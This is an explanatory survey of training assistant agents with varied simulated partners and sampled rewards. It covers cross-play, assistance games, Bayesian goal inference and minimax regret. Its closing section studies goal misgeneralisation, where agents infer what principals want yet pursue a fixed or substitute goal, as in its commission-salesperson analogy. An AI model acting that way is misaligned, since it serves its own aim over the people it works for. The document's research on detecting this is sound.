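# Training assistants with randomized human partners and sampled reward functions

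## How the training works and what is in question

Training with randomized partners is a method in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The program practises a shared task with many simulated people, who differ in their habits, skill or goals. It isn't told which partner it has, so to score well it has to watch its partner and adjust. Researchers hope that a program trained this way will work well with real people, who also differ from one another and seldom spell out what they want.

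The trained agent is the program that learns (much of the literature calls it the ego agent). Its partner is whoever acts alongside it, and the partner population is the set of simulated partners it meets in training. A principal is a partner whose wishes the agent is meant to serve, and an assistant is a trained agent whose reward depends on its partner's goal.

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions the agent can take, a rule giving the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function that assigns a number to what happens at each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent has observed. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. When two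 players share a reward, the expected return depends on both their policies and is written J(π₁, π₂). The best response to one player's fixed policy is the policy for the other player that makes J largest.

Self-play is the easiest way to give the agent a partner. The agent practises with a copy of itself, or with a second agent that learns alongside it, and training changes both to increase J. Self-play has produced programs that beat human experts at Go, StarCraft and Dota.

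### Why self-play fails with strangers

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, attribute those successes to the games being competitive. When one side's gain is the other's loss, a self-play agent prepares for the strongest reply, so a human mistake can only help it. In their example game tree, the agent chooses a branch expecting 3 points and gets 7 because the human makes a mistake. When both players have the same payoff, expecting good play hurts them both if the human errs. In the cooperative version of the tree, the agent chooses a branch expecting 8 points but gets 1 because its partner makes the wrong move.

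Human error is one cause of failed coordination, but two flawless agents can also fail together. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate this with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without talking and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A pair trained through self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 point every time, but a pair from a separate training run may settle on a different one. When players from separate runs are paired, they match about one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. They would do far better with the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out, but self-play gives agents no incentive to choose it.

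A lever habit of this sort is a private convention that works because both copies have it, and nothing in the task favours it over the alternatives. Hanabi, a cooperative card game, allows much more elaborate conventions. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and pass information through a limited supply of hints. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with one leading self-play method, varying the network design and the random seed. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their own training partners, but only 2.52 with each other. In one pair, an agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

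Pairing separately trained agents in this way is called cross-play. The drop from the self-play score to the cross-play score is the standard measure of how much agents rely on private conventions. It is easy to obtain because no human has to take part, but a drop shows only that something went wrong between the two agents. The cause may be a clash of conventions or a more mundane problem, as results from the game Overcooked will show.

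### Three lines of research

Ad hoc teamwork is the oldest of the three fields that work on the problem. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues introduced it in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010) with a story about a cyclist who falls in a foreign park. Several strangers with the same goal run to help, but they share no language, and nobody knows who has a phone or who can give first aid. They posed the challenge of building a single agent that could join such a group. To test an agent, they proposed drawing a competent team from a pool, replacing one member at random with the agent, and recording the team's score.

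They also suggested giving the agent a toolbox, with one tool for each class of teammate, and a method for recognising which class it is facing. Much of the field took this approach. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, describe the common "type-based" methods, which start from a set of hypothesised partner types, each a complete way of choosing actions. The agent assumes that any newcomer is one of these types and updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule as it watches the newcomer act.

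Zero-shot coordination, introduced a decade later, addresses a different problem. Hu and colleagues imagined several designers, such as rival makers of self-driving cars, whose agents will meet without ever having trained together. The designers can agree on a training method but not on a policy, so they need to decide which method to use. Hu and colleagues proposed other-play, which shuffles the game's interchangeable labels (such as the colours in Hanabi) separately for each player during training, so that conventions based on arbitrary labels stop working. In the lever game, this leads both players to choose the 0.9 lever.

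Partners in this problem are easier to work with than those in ad hoc teamwork, because they were also designed to work with strangers. But the agent has no time to study its partner, and in the pure form of the problem its policy is already fixed when they meet. The usual test is a simplification, since researchers nearly always pair agents from different training runs of a single program instead of agents from programs that different people wrote. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked this simplification for other-play by varying the details of the code. Agents from different versions scored 4.85 together on average, and agents from the same version scored 4.89, so the simplification seems sound, at least for one method in one game.

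In both of these fields the agent usually knows what the team is trying to do. Assistance games drop that assumption. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes a user who picks a goal at the start of each episode, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open. The assistant sees every action the user takes but never the goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) arrives at much the same structure from the problem of giving machines the right objective. It gives the example of a robot that learns, by watching someone in the morning, that the person wants coffee. The robot should want the person to get what they want, rather than want coffee itself, and should become better at helping as it learns.

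Fern and colleagues treat the user as part of the environment, with a fixed way of behaving, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the human as a second player. This player may accept a worse result now to show the robot something useful for later.

### The assistance game written out

The game has a set S of world states and two sets of actions, Aᴴ for the human and Aᴿ for the assistant. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state once both have acted. The reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) depends on the state, both actions, and a parameter θ from a set Θ of possible reward parameters.

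An episode begins with a random draw of a starting state and a θ from a distribution P₀. The human sees θ. The assistant does not, though it knows P₀ and therefore how likely each θ was beforehand. At every step both players observe the state and act, both receive the same reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), and each sees what the other did. A solution is a pair of policies that maximises

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ],

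where E averages over the draw from P₀ and over whatever chance there is in the policies and the world. The human's policy can depend on θ. The assistant's can depend only on the history of states and actions.

The reward has no term for learning, asking or teaching. These behaviors increase the reward only because an assistant that knows θ earns more for both players. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of policies uses nothing from the past except the assistant's current belief, which assigns a probability to each θ. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give a small example in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and only the person knows which of two Tetris-like shapes they are building. The first block gives the robot no information about the shape, because either shape can start with it. The robot's belief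 can change only when the person makes a placement that is more likely under one shape than the other.

θ need not be anything so simple as a shape. In a programming task, as Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, suggest, it could be the set of tests that the finished code has to pass. In practice researchers often fix the human's side of the game with a human model, a simulated person who stands in for real ones, and train the assistant as a best response to that model. The assistant can then be only as good as the model allows.

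### Overcooked

Most of the experiments use Carroll and colleagues' simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks move about a small grid. A cook can step in four directions, stand still, or "interact" with whatever is in front of it. Three onions go into a pot and cook for 20 time steps. One of the cooks then puts the soup in a dish and carries it to the serving area, which earns both players 20 points. A typical experimental game lasts 400 steps.

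The five original layouts make different demands. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks collide. In Asymmetric Advantages each cook is better placed for some jobs than for others, and in Coordination Ring they must circulate without blocking each other. In Forced Coordination neither cook can reach everything, so they must pass items to each other. In Counter Circuit passing onions over a counter works better than carrying them around it. Both players see the whole kitchen and know how points are scored, so in the original game a partner has no hidden goal, and the agent is uncertain only about how the partner will make soup.

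Self-play agents do badly with strangers here too, but more because they freeze up in situations they have never seen, such as a plate on an unexpected counter, than because their conventions clash. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents separately in each layout. In Counter Circuit, the agents averaged 163 points with their own copies and 59 with each other. The researchers then repeated the training but started episodes from situations that had come up when different agents played together. Each agent still practised only with itself, yet the average score between different agents rose to 140. In Forced Coordination it rose from 138 to 193, close to the self-play score of 200.

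### Three designs that look alike

"Training with diverse partners" can mean three different things, depending on what varies and whose reward the agent earns.

In design (a), the partners' policies vary, but all agents share one reward. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) describes training with a diverse population under shared rewards as a dominant method in its field. Fictitious co-play, a well-known instance, trains several pairs by self-play and keeps each finished partner along with two earlier, less skilled snapshots of it. A new agent then trains with partners drawn at random from this collection. The partners differ in their conventions because they come from separately trained pairs, and in skill because the collection includes the earlier snapshots.

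The scheme's weakness is that all these partners pursue the same goal. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) show this in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, using a kitchen with orders for onion soup and tomato soup, where the tomatoes are far away. Every partner ended up cooking onion soup because it was more efficient. When the resulting agent met a partner who fetched only tomatoes, it kept adding onions, and the mixed soup was worth nothing.

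Design (b), which Yu and colleagues use in their method, hidden-utility self-play, gives the partners different rewards while the trained agent still earns the fixed task reward. An agent that has practised with tomato lovers has good reason to fetch tomatoes for them, since a finished tomato soup scores and a spoiled pot does not. But the agent's reward never includes the partner's liking for tomatoes. If a partner wanted to line up plates along the counter, which scores nothing, the agent's best response would be to cook around the plates, or to take one whenever it needed it.

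*Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) uses a closely related design. The agent and its partner may have different target fruit, and the agent earns points only for its own. Because some fruit takes two to collect, the agent benefits from knowing its partner's goal, but it uses that knowledge to decide whether joining the partner is worthwhile.

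Design (c) varies the partners' rewards and gives the agent the same reward as its current partner. This is the assistance game. The largest example so far is AssistanceZero, in which a simulated player knows the plan of a Minecraft house and the assistant has to help build it. Under this design, the agent would help the plate-arranging partner with the plates.

Only design (c) trains an assistant in the strict sense. In designs (a) and (b), the agent's objective is the same in every episode, and the agent treats its partner's wishes as facts about its working conditions. Such an agent may still be pleasant and useful to work with, but its success is weak evidence about what an agent would do for someone whose wishes conflict with the task score. Even design (c) may not produce deference, meaning an aim that changes when the principal's wishes change, because some fixed set of values might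 earn the same reward across all the principals in training.

### Goal inference or type-fitting

An agent that does well with a varied population of training partners may have learned either goal inference or type-fitting. In goal inference, the agent works out what its partner wants from the partner's behaviour, even if no training partner wanted the same thing, and acts on that. In type-fitting, it recognises which training partner the current one resembles and repeats the response that worked with that partner. The two can be impossible to tell apart when the agent is paired with its training partners. If some of those partners prefer onions and others prefer tomatoes, both kinds of agent will watch the first few moves and then carry the right vegetable.

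The most informative test pairs the agent with a partner it never met in training, whose goal is also new. For example, the partner might want soup with two onions and one tomato. An agent that fits partners to types it saw in training would see the onions going in, classify the partner as an onion lover and bring a third onion. An agent that infers goals should eventually bring the tomato, perhaps after the partner has rejected an onion or two. A second test would separate habits from goals by using a partner who walks like the onion lovers in training but wants what the tomato lovers wanted. If the agent goes by the walking style and brings onions, it has learned to recognise its training partners instead of inferring goals.

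Most experiments are less clean than this. Often the held-out partner moves differently but wants the same soup, which tests robustness more than inference. Team scores can also mislead. Carroll and colleagues suspect that mixed human and AI teams did well at Dota because the AI players were individually strong. A more informative test is to look at what the agent does just after the partner has revealed something about what they want, and whether it would have done the same with a partner who wanted something else.

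The line between the two abilities is also not perfectly sharp. Under Bayes' rule, a goal that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the partner does, so every agent that infers goals this way needs a prior range of goals to choose from. Type-fitting is the case where that range is limited to the partners met in training. Laidlaw and colleagues tested their assistant on houses absent from its training set, which is a real test of new goals. But the new houses came from the same collection as the old ones, and an assistant can dig a foundation while knowing very little about the particular house. Success with a new goal therefore proves more when the goal is further from those in training and when more of the work requires knowing it.

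## What theory predicts about inferring a partner's goal

If training goes perfectly, the agent's policy is the best response to its whole population of partners. The agent then acts as if it began each episode with a probability for each training partner, equal to that partner's frequency in training, and updated these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every move its current partner made. Designers don't have to program this behaviour, because it follows from maximising average reward across partners. It explains much of what these agents can and can't infer about a new partner.

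### From an average to a belief

The population contains K partner types, and P(k) is the share of training episodes with type k. Each type is a rule πₖ(a | h) that gives the probability of action a after history h. The agent's policy πᴿ is trained to maximize its average return over the types, Σₖ P(k) J(πₖ, πᴿ).

Now collect all the training episodes that pass through one particular history h. In some of them the partner was type 1, in others type 2, and so on. The share with type k is

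P(k | h) = P(k) Πₜ πₖ(aₜ | hₜ) / Σⱼ P(j) Πₜ πⱼ(aₜ | hₜ),

where aₜ is the partner's action at step t, hₜ is the history up to then, and Πₜ multiplies over the steps so far. This is Bayes' rule with the training frequencies as the prior. Chance events in the world and the agent's own choices drop out, because their probabilities are the same for every type.

The agent can't tell these episodes apart, so it has to follow the same policy in all of them. The choice with the highest average return is the one with the highest expected return when each type k is weighted by P(k | h). A best response therefore chooses as a Bayesian would at every history that can occur in training, whether or not the network represents probabilities explicitly. Choices at histories that never occur in training don't affect the average, so the argument doesn't constrain them. It also doesn't establish what goal the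 agent learns, and it assumes that the agent has memory, since a policy that responds only to the current state can't use earlier moves.

An agent of this kind has a reason to investigate its partner. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) analyses an algorithm that looks ahead through all possible continuations of the game and weights each one by the agent's current beliefs. Since those continuations include what the agent would learn, an action can be worth taking just because the reaction to it will reveal the partner's type. The computation grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead, and the benefit of exploring depends on the true type being on the agent's list of possible types.

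### The juice drinker

A small example shows what happens when the partner's goal did not appear in training. An agent watches a person walk around a shop and then fetches them a drink. In training it met two types of people equally often. Tea drinkers visit the tea, coffee and juice shelves with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and coffee drinkers with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The agent now meets someone who wants juice and who visits the juice shelf three times, then the tea shelf once.

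The three juice visits leave the agent's belief at 50/50, because each has probability 0.1 for both tea drinkers and coffee drinkers. The single tea visit is eight times as likely for a tea drinker as for a coffee drinker, so it raises the agent's probability that the person wants tea to 0.8/0.9, or 89%.

Now suppose that 1% of training partners had been juice drinkers, who visit the shelves with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, with the rest split evenly between tea and coffee. The same four visits have a very different effect:

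| After | Two types: belief in tea | Three types: belief in tea | Three types: belief in juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| no visits | 50% | 49.5% | 1% |
| juice | 50% | 46% | 7% |
| juice, juice | 50% | 30% | 39% |
| juice, juice, juice | 50% | 8% | 84% |
| juice, juice, juice, tea | 89% | 41% | 53% |

The fourth visit makes the agent somewhat less confident, but juice remains its best guess. Whether training included any juice drinkers matters much more than their exact share. Each juice visit multiplies the odds in favour of juice by eight, so even if only one training partner in 10,000 had been a juice drinker, five juice visits in a row would raise the agent's belief in juice to about 77%.

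Watching for longer makes the two-type agent worse. Its belief depends only on the gap between the numbers of tea and coffee visits, and a juice drinker makes both kinds of visit equally often. So the gap drifts at random, and its typical size grows with the square root of the number of visits. After a hundred visits it will usually be around three or four in either direction, and a gap of three makes the agent 99.8% sure of a drink the person doesn't want.

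This is a pure case of type-fitting. The agent reasoned correctly, because people in training occasionally visited the juice three times in a row, and whenever they did, they wanted tea or coffee.

### Assistance as a problem for one agent

In an assistance game, the assistant does not know the reward parameter θ. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that once the human's policy is fixed, finding the assistant's best response is equivalent to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a single-agent decision problem in which part of the state is hidden from the agent.

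The construction folds the human into the environment. The state becomes the pair (s, θ), of which the assistant sees only s. When the assistant takes action aᴿ, the chance of reaching a new world state s′ is

P(s′ | s, θ, aᴿ) = Σ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ),

where the sum runs over the human's possible actions aᴴ and T is the game's transition rule. The value of θ stays the same all episode. After seeing aᴴ, the assistant multiplies its belief in each θ by πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. This is the update from the shop, with goals in place of types.

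Fern and colleagues describe the same structure as a set of ordinary decision problems, one for each goal, in which the assistant doesn't know which problem it faces. The user's policy doesn't have to be optimal, which makes the framework very general and very hard to solve. They prove that deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, even if the world itself has no randomness. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast method for solving them. For ordinary POMDPs without randomness, the same question is only NP-complete, which most computer scientists believe is easier. The extra difficulty comes from the user, whose unpredictable choices can have the same effect as randomness in the world. In the games constructed for the proof, the user's actions reveal almost nothing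 about the goal until the episode ends.

Real users are rarely that uninformative, so Fern and colleagues also study an easier case. The user can do the task alone and accepts help whenever it is useful, wrong help does no harm, and each accepted piece of help earns a bonus of 1. Compared with an assistant that knows the goal, a short-sighted assistant that doesn't plan to gather information then loses on average no more than the entropy of the goal distribution. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. Eight equally likely goals have an entropy of three bits, so the short-sighted assistant earns on average at most about three fewer bonuses, however long the task is.

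The reduction depends heavily on the human's policy being fixed. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out that in an assistance game, the change in the robot's belief depends on the human's entire policy as well as the action the robot saw. Reaching for the juice means something different when a person is simply shopping than when they know the assistant is watching and have started to exaggerate for its benefit. An assistant trained with the first kind of person will misread the second, even if both want a drink it has encountered many times.

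### What survives when the types are wrong

Albrecht and colleagues give the most thorough account of when an agent can trust its beliefs about its partner's type. They start with the favourable case, in which the partner keeps a single type throughout, that type is on the agent's list, and the agent initially gives every type on the list a positive probability. The agent's predictions of its partner's future behaviour then become arbitrarily accurate over time.

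An agent can predict its partner's behavior accurately without knowing the partner's type. In one example, two types of partner cooperate for as long as the agent does. If the agent defects, one type turns permanently hostile with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. Once hostile, both types behave identically, so the agent predicts every move correctly but never becomes certain which type it provoked. This matters more for an assistant, because two people who have behaved alike so far can still want different things next.

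People who change their minds violate the first condition. Albrecht and colleagues consider a partner who is randomly reassigned at every step to one of two types, one that always plays A and one that always plays B. Once the partner has played both actions, both types have a probability of zero, and the formula requires dividing by zero. Adding the probabilities of the partner's actions instead of multiplying them works in this example but gives wrong probabilities in others. If the partner always plays A, for instance, the new rule converges to a probability of only 2/3 for the correct type and 1/3 for a type that picks A or B by tossing a coin.

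The prior can also matter after the agent has identified its partner's type. In simulated games, the agent often did this within three to five rounds, but its starting beliefs still affected its long-run payoffs because its early, uninformed moves had influenced how its partner played from then on.

The agent may finish its task even when its list of possible types omits the partner's true type. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, the partner alternates between left and right, and the agent has to match the partner's choice once. The agent's list holds two wrong types, one that always goes right and one that repeats left, right, right. Both correctly predict right on the second move, so the agent succeeds. But if the list holds only a type that alternates in the opposite order, the agent picks the wrong side every time and keeps expecting to succeed. Albrecht and colleagues call a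 list "critical" if it can trap the agent in this way.

Their theorems compare the agent with an ideal agent that always knows its partner's type. Suppose the list isn't critical and every action the agent picks has some chance of leading to success. Then the agent has a chance of finishing whenever the ideal agent does. If it only picks actions that the ideal agent might also have picked, and doesn't discount later rewards, it finishes with the same probability. Finishing just as quickly requires the stronger condition that the two agents move through the game's states with matching probabilities.

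These theorems assume that the agent can recognise when the task is complete without knowing anything about its partner. The payoff is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. This fits a kitchen where every soup scores the same, and wrong types may do little harm there. The assumption fails in the shop, because the task is complete only when the person has the drink they wanted. An agent with only tea and coffee on its list never fetches juice or has reason to think it should.

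The agent's beliefs can't reveal that its partner matches none of the types on the list, because they only rank those types against one another. Albrecht and colleagues stress that such beliefs are "no measure of truth". The agent could still detect the mismatch from the partner's moves, since the chance of three or more juice visits out of four is about 0.4% under either of the two training types. Albrecht and colleagues propose a statistical test along these lines, which compares the partner's actual moves with moves generated from the hypothesised type and rejects the type if the two differ too much. The agent can then switch to a cautious policy or look for new types. In their experiments the test was accurate and took little computation. Ordinary training with a population gives an agent no incentive to learn such a check, because the partner in training is always one of the types on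 the list.

### Preparing for the worst mix of partners

Even if the list is complete, the frequencies may be wrong. Developers usually draw training partners uniformly, and there is no reason to expect the public to arrive in those proportions. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, let an adversary choose the proportions instead. If U(π, β) is the expected return of policy π when partners come from distribution β, the agent looks for the policy that achieves

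max over π of min over β of U(π, β).

While the agent improves its policy, the adversary shifts weight towards the partners with whom the agent does worst. With finitely many partners and a finite game, there is a stable solution in which the agent's policy is a best response to the worst distribution of partners. That policy's expected return under any other mix of the same partners is guaranteed to be at least as high as under the worst one.

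"Worst" can mean the lowest return or the largest regret, where regret is the gap between what the agent achieves with a partner and the best anyone could achieve with that partner. The choice makes a large difference. Suppose the agent has to fetch a drink before it has seen anything. Tea is worth 10 to a tea drinker, and coffee from a bad machine is worth 1 to a coffee drinker. To maximise the lowest return, the agent should fetch coffee ten times out of eleven, which neglects tea drinkers to provide a small benefit to people it can barely help. To minimise the largest regret, it should fetch tea ten times out of eleven. Villin and colleagues give methods for both. Regret seems the better fit for assistance, since some people's goals will always be harder to serve.

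Neither version helps the juice drinker, because the adversary can reweight the partners in the training set but can't add new ones. The guarantee covers only mixtures of those partners. The agent still does Bayesian inference over a fixed list of partners, but it no longer assumes that their training frequencies are right.

### What learning algorithms can guarantee

Another approach is to make general assumptions about how people behave, without listing types. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, study repeated games in which each player's payoffs are private. They assume that members of the population the agent will join are individually sensible, meaning that over a whole game each does almost as well as it would have done with the best single action in hindsight. They also assume that members cooperate well with one another, so that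 any two of them do nearly as well as they would in some efficient equilibrium of the game.

Even these assumptions aren't enough for a newcomer to cooperate at first meeting, because the population might use a handshake. Its members could signal their goals in an arbitrary code during their opening moves, settle on the matching plan, and fall back on a cautious strategy with anyone who gets the code wrong. A newcomer that hasn't seen the code would look like an impostor to them, however well it reasons about goals.

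So the agent has to learn from records of members playing together. The number of examples needed for pure imitation grows exponentially with the length of the game, since a member's next move may depend on everything that has happened so far. Loftin and colleagues prove that the agent needs far fewer if it imitates members only until play settles into an efficient pattern, and then commits to that pattern. A sensible partner will keep to the pattern or switch to something better for itself. This result depends on members being sensible and cooperating well with one another. If they are sensible but don't cooperate well, there are populations for which even unlimited data isn't enough to teach the agent to serve its partner well. The records must also show what each player wanted, and data on real people seldom includes that.

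*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) gives the first efficient learning algorithms with proofs for assistance games proper. It considers a person and an assistant who interact for T rounds. In each round the person sees their current preference and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward. The difficulty is that they have to agree on what each action means. With 20 preferences and 20 actions for each player, there are about 10⁵² possible pairs of policies.

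Over many rounds, their algorithms raise the average reward to at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Over T rounds, the total shortfall below this level grows no faster than roughly T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks as T^(−1/4), and halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds. If the human and assistant start with a shared codebook that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies, the total shortfall grows only as the square root of T, and halving the shortfall per round takes four times as many rounds. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction than 1 − 1/e unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most researchers believe they are not.

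The guarantee holds only under demanding conditions. The person's preferences may change from round to round, but the sequence must be fixed in advance and can't depend on what the assistant does. The assistant must see the true reward after every round, which is more than most users provide. The person, like the assistant, must run an algorithm, and theirs must seldom change what their actions mean, so that the assistant has time to learn the meanings. The pair learn a shared code, which is useful if they will work together for a long time, but the result has little bearing on an assistant that meets a stranger for ten minutes.

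### The same actions can come from different goals

Even when the list includes every possible goal, the agent has to know how people turn goals into actions, because the update multiplies its belief in each goal θ by πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), the probability that a person with that goal would act this way. In an interview for AXRP (2020), a podcast about AI safety research, the host Daniel Filan told the researcher Rohin Shah that to work out what people are trying to do, we have to work out how they are trying to do it. Shah agreed and said that existing methods assumed people act optimally, which is clearly false.

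Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot determine a person's reward function. They model behaviour as the result of a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and many pairs give the same one. Someone who keeps going to the juice shelf may want juice and be good at getting it. They may also hate juice but always choose what they like least, or want nothing in particular and walk there out of habit. These three people behave identically in every situation, so no amount of observation can distinguish them. In Bayesian terms, two explanations that give every action the same probability keep the relative odds they had in the prior.

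Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't work in general, because absurd pairs of goal and competence, such as the perfectly incompetent juice hater, are about as short to write down as the sensible one. Inferring a goal therefore requires an assumption about people that their behaviour alone doesn't show. Fern and colleagues, for instance, start from a prior that favours users who are close to rational.

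The ambiguity also arises in plausible cases. A common human model makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is how good the action is for the person's goal and β is how reliably they choose well. Only the product βQ affects behaviour, so a person who cares a great deal but chooses carelessly behaves exactly like one who cares half as much and is twice as reliable. An assistant that has to weigh this person's wishes against something else, such as another person's time, should treat the two cases differently but can't tell them apart.

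An assistant can predict a person's actions without knowing which pair is correct, since all the pairs predict the same actions, but it needs to know this to help. Someone who goes to the juice shelf may want juice, or may want tea and need directions to the right shelf. This problem is hidden in simulation because the developer chooses how simulated people pursue their goals, and an agent trained with them learns that choice. With a real person, the agent still interprets behaviour using the developer's assumptions, so it can be confidently wrong even about a goal it has encountered many times. The flexibility that makes rewards hard to recover also makes them a convenient way to generate varied partners, as Yu and colleagues do.

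### Networks that depart from the best response

The analysis above of the juice drinker assumes a perfect best response, but a trained network only approximates one. This difference could help the stranger. Laidlaw and colleagues draw the goal of each training episode from a fixed set of Minecraft houses. A perfect best response to that set would treat any other house as impossible, so an assistant that infers the plan of a new house cannot have learned the perfect solution to its training problem.

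The clearest measurement of such a departure comes from a task without partners. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to predict numbers. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. The network saw up to sixteen examples, each made of eight input numbers and their weighted sum with noise added, and had to predict the sum for the next input. The researchers drew a fixed set of M tasks from a bell-shaped distribution, trained the network only on those, and then tested it on new tasks drawn from the same distribution.

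The setting is useful because two ideal solutions are known exactly. A Bayesian who assumes the M training tasks are the only possible ones predicts with an average of those M lists of weights, in which the lists that better fit the examples so far count more. The shop agent uses the same method. A Bayesian who assumes every list of weights is possible uses ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works equally well on tasks that weren't in the training set.

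With up to about 64 training tasks, the network matched the first solution, doing very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. Its predictions moved towards ridge regression as the number of tasks grew. In the main experiment, Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (roughly 16,000 to 33,000). Below this threshold, more data on the same tasks fitted the network more closely to them, while above it the extra data made the network better at new tasks. Above the threshold, the network did slightly worse on its training objective than the first Bayesian would have, and that shortfall let it solve new tasks. The threshold rose with network size and fell with a stronger penalty on large network weights.

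Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, note that the test tasks in this experiment came from the same distribution as the training tasks, and that other experiments have found only a limited ability to generalise beyond the training distribution. Their own analysis shows that the number of training tasks isn't all that matters, because how often unusual tasks appear also has an effect. If extreme tasks are fairly common, the network is better at recognising which task it faces when conditions shift, but it generalises less well from a limited amount of training data.

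The regression result makes it reasonable to hypothesize that an agent with enough training partners will start to infer goals, but isn't evidence that it will. The network in the regression experiments is given the correct sum after each input, whereas an assistant never sees its partner's goal. An agent's actions also change what its partner does, while the network's predictions don't affect the next example. Every regression task has the same simple form, so one short method solves them all, and nobody knows whether a comparably short method covers the ways people pursue what they want. The figure of 16,000 tasks is the least likely part of the result to carry over, because it applies to lists of eight numbers and rose when Raventós and colleagues made the lists longer.

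## Can varied principals separate deference from fixed values?

An agent can work out exactly what its principal wants and still aim at something else. A salesperson on commission may know that a customer wants the cheap kettle and use that knowledge to sell them the expensive one. How an agent uses such knowledge depends on the aims it acquired in training. The hope is that training with principals who want different things will favour deference over any fixed set of values.

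### How variation breaks the tie

If each person names the drink they want, the agent that fetches drinks doesn't have to infer it. The agent scores 1 for bringing that drink and 0 for anything else. If everyone in training wants tea, an agent that always brings tea and an agent that brings whatever its principal wants take the same actions and score 1 in every episode. More data of the same kind can't separate them, because the reward depends only on what the agent does. Which one the developer gets depends on the network's random starting weights and on the kinds of rule it learns most easily.

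Now suppose that half the people in training want coffee. The agent that always brings tea scores 0.5 on average, and the deferential agent still scores 1, so training moves the network away from the fixed rule. If there are n equally common goals and each action can satisfy only one of them, the best fixed rule scores 1/n.

Type-fitting also scores 1, however. A lookup policy, with one entry for tea drinkers and one for coffee drinkers, has no general aim of giving people what they want, but only a goal that was absent from training will expose it:

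| Policy | Everyone in training wants tea | Half want tea, half coffee | A new person wants juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bring tea | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Look up the drink for a known type | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bring what the principal wants | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Failing the juice test is informative only if the agent could have fetched juice. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) includes this condition in its definition of the problem. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained agent keeps the abilities it needs for the intended goal, but its behaviour in a new situation fits some other goal that also did well in training. An agent that has never seen the juice shelf may fail because it doesn't know where the juice is. A developer could rule this out by training the agent to restock the juice when no customers are present, then checking whether it uses that skill for a customer.

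Varying the principals separates deference from fixed values only if their goals conflict. If some people want tea and others want coffee, but nobody minds a spare cup, an agent that brings everyone both scores 1 without considering what each person wants. The conflicts also have to be common enough to affect training. If one person in a thousand wants coffee and the rest want tea, always bringing tea scores 0.999, and training is rarely precise enough for that small a loss to change the agent's behavior.

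*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) states the second condition precisely. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and training may stop anywhere within ε of the best possible average return. If the episodes that distinguish the intended goal from a substitute make up a share of ε or less, training can end with a policy that pursues the substitute everywhere. In one experiment, a simulated mouse was rewarded for reaching cheese that nearly always lay in the top-left corner of a maze. After ordinary training, the mouse went to the corner wherever the cheese was, unless the cheese had been elsewhere in about 10% of the training mazes. In another task, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and separating the two in 1% of the training mazes was enough to prevent the same kind of error.

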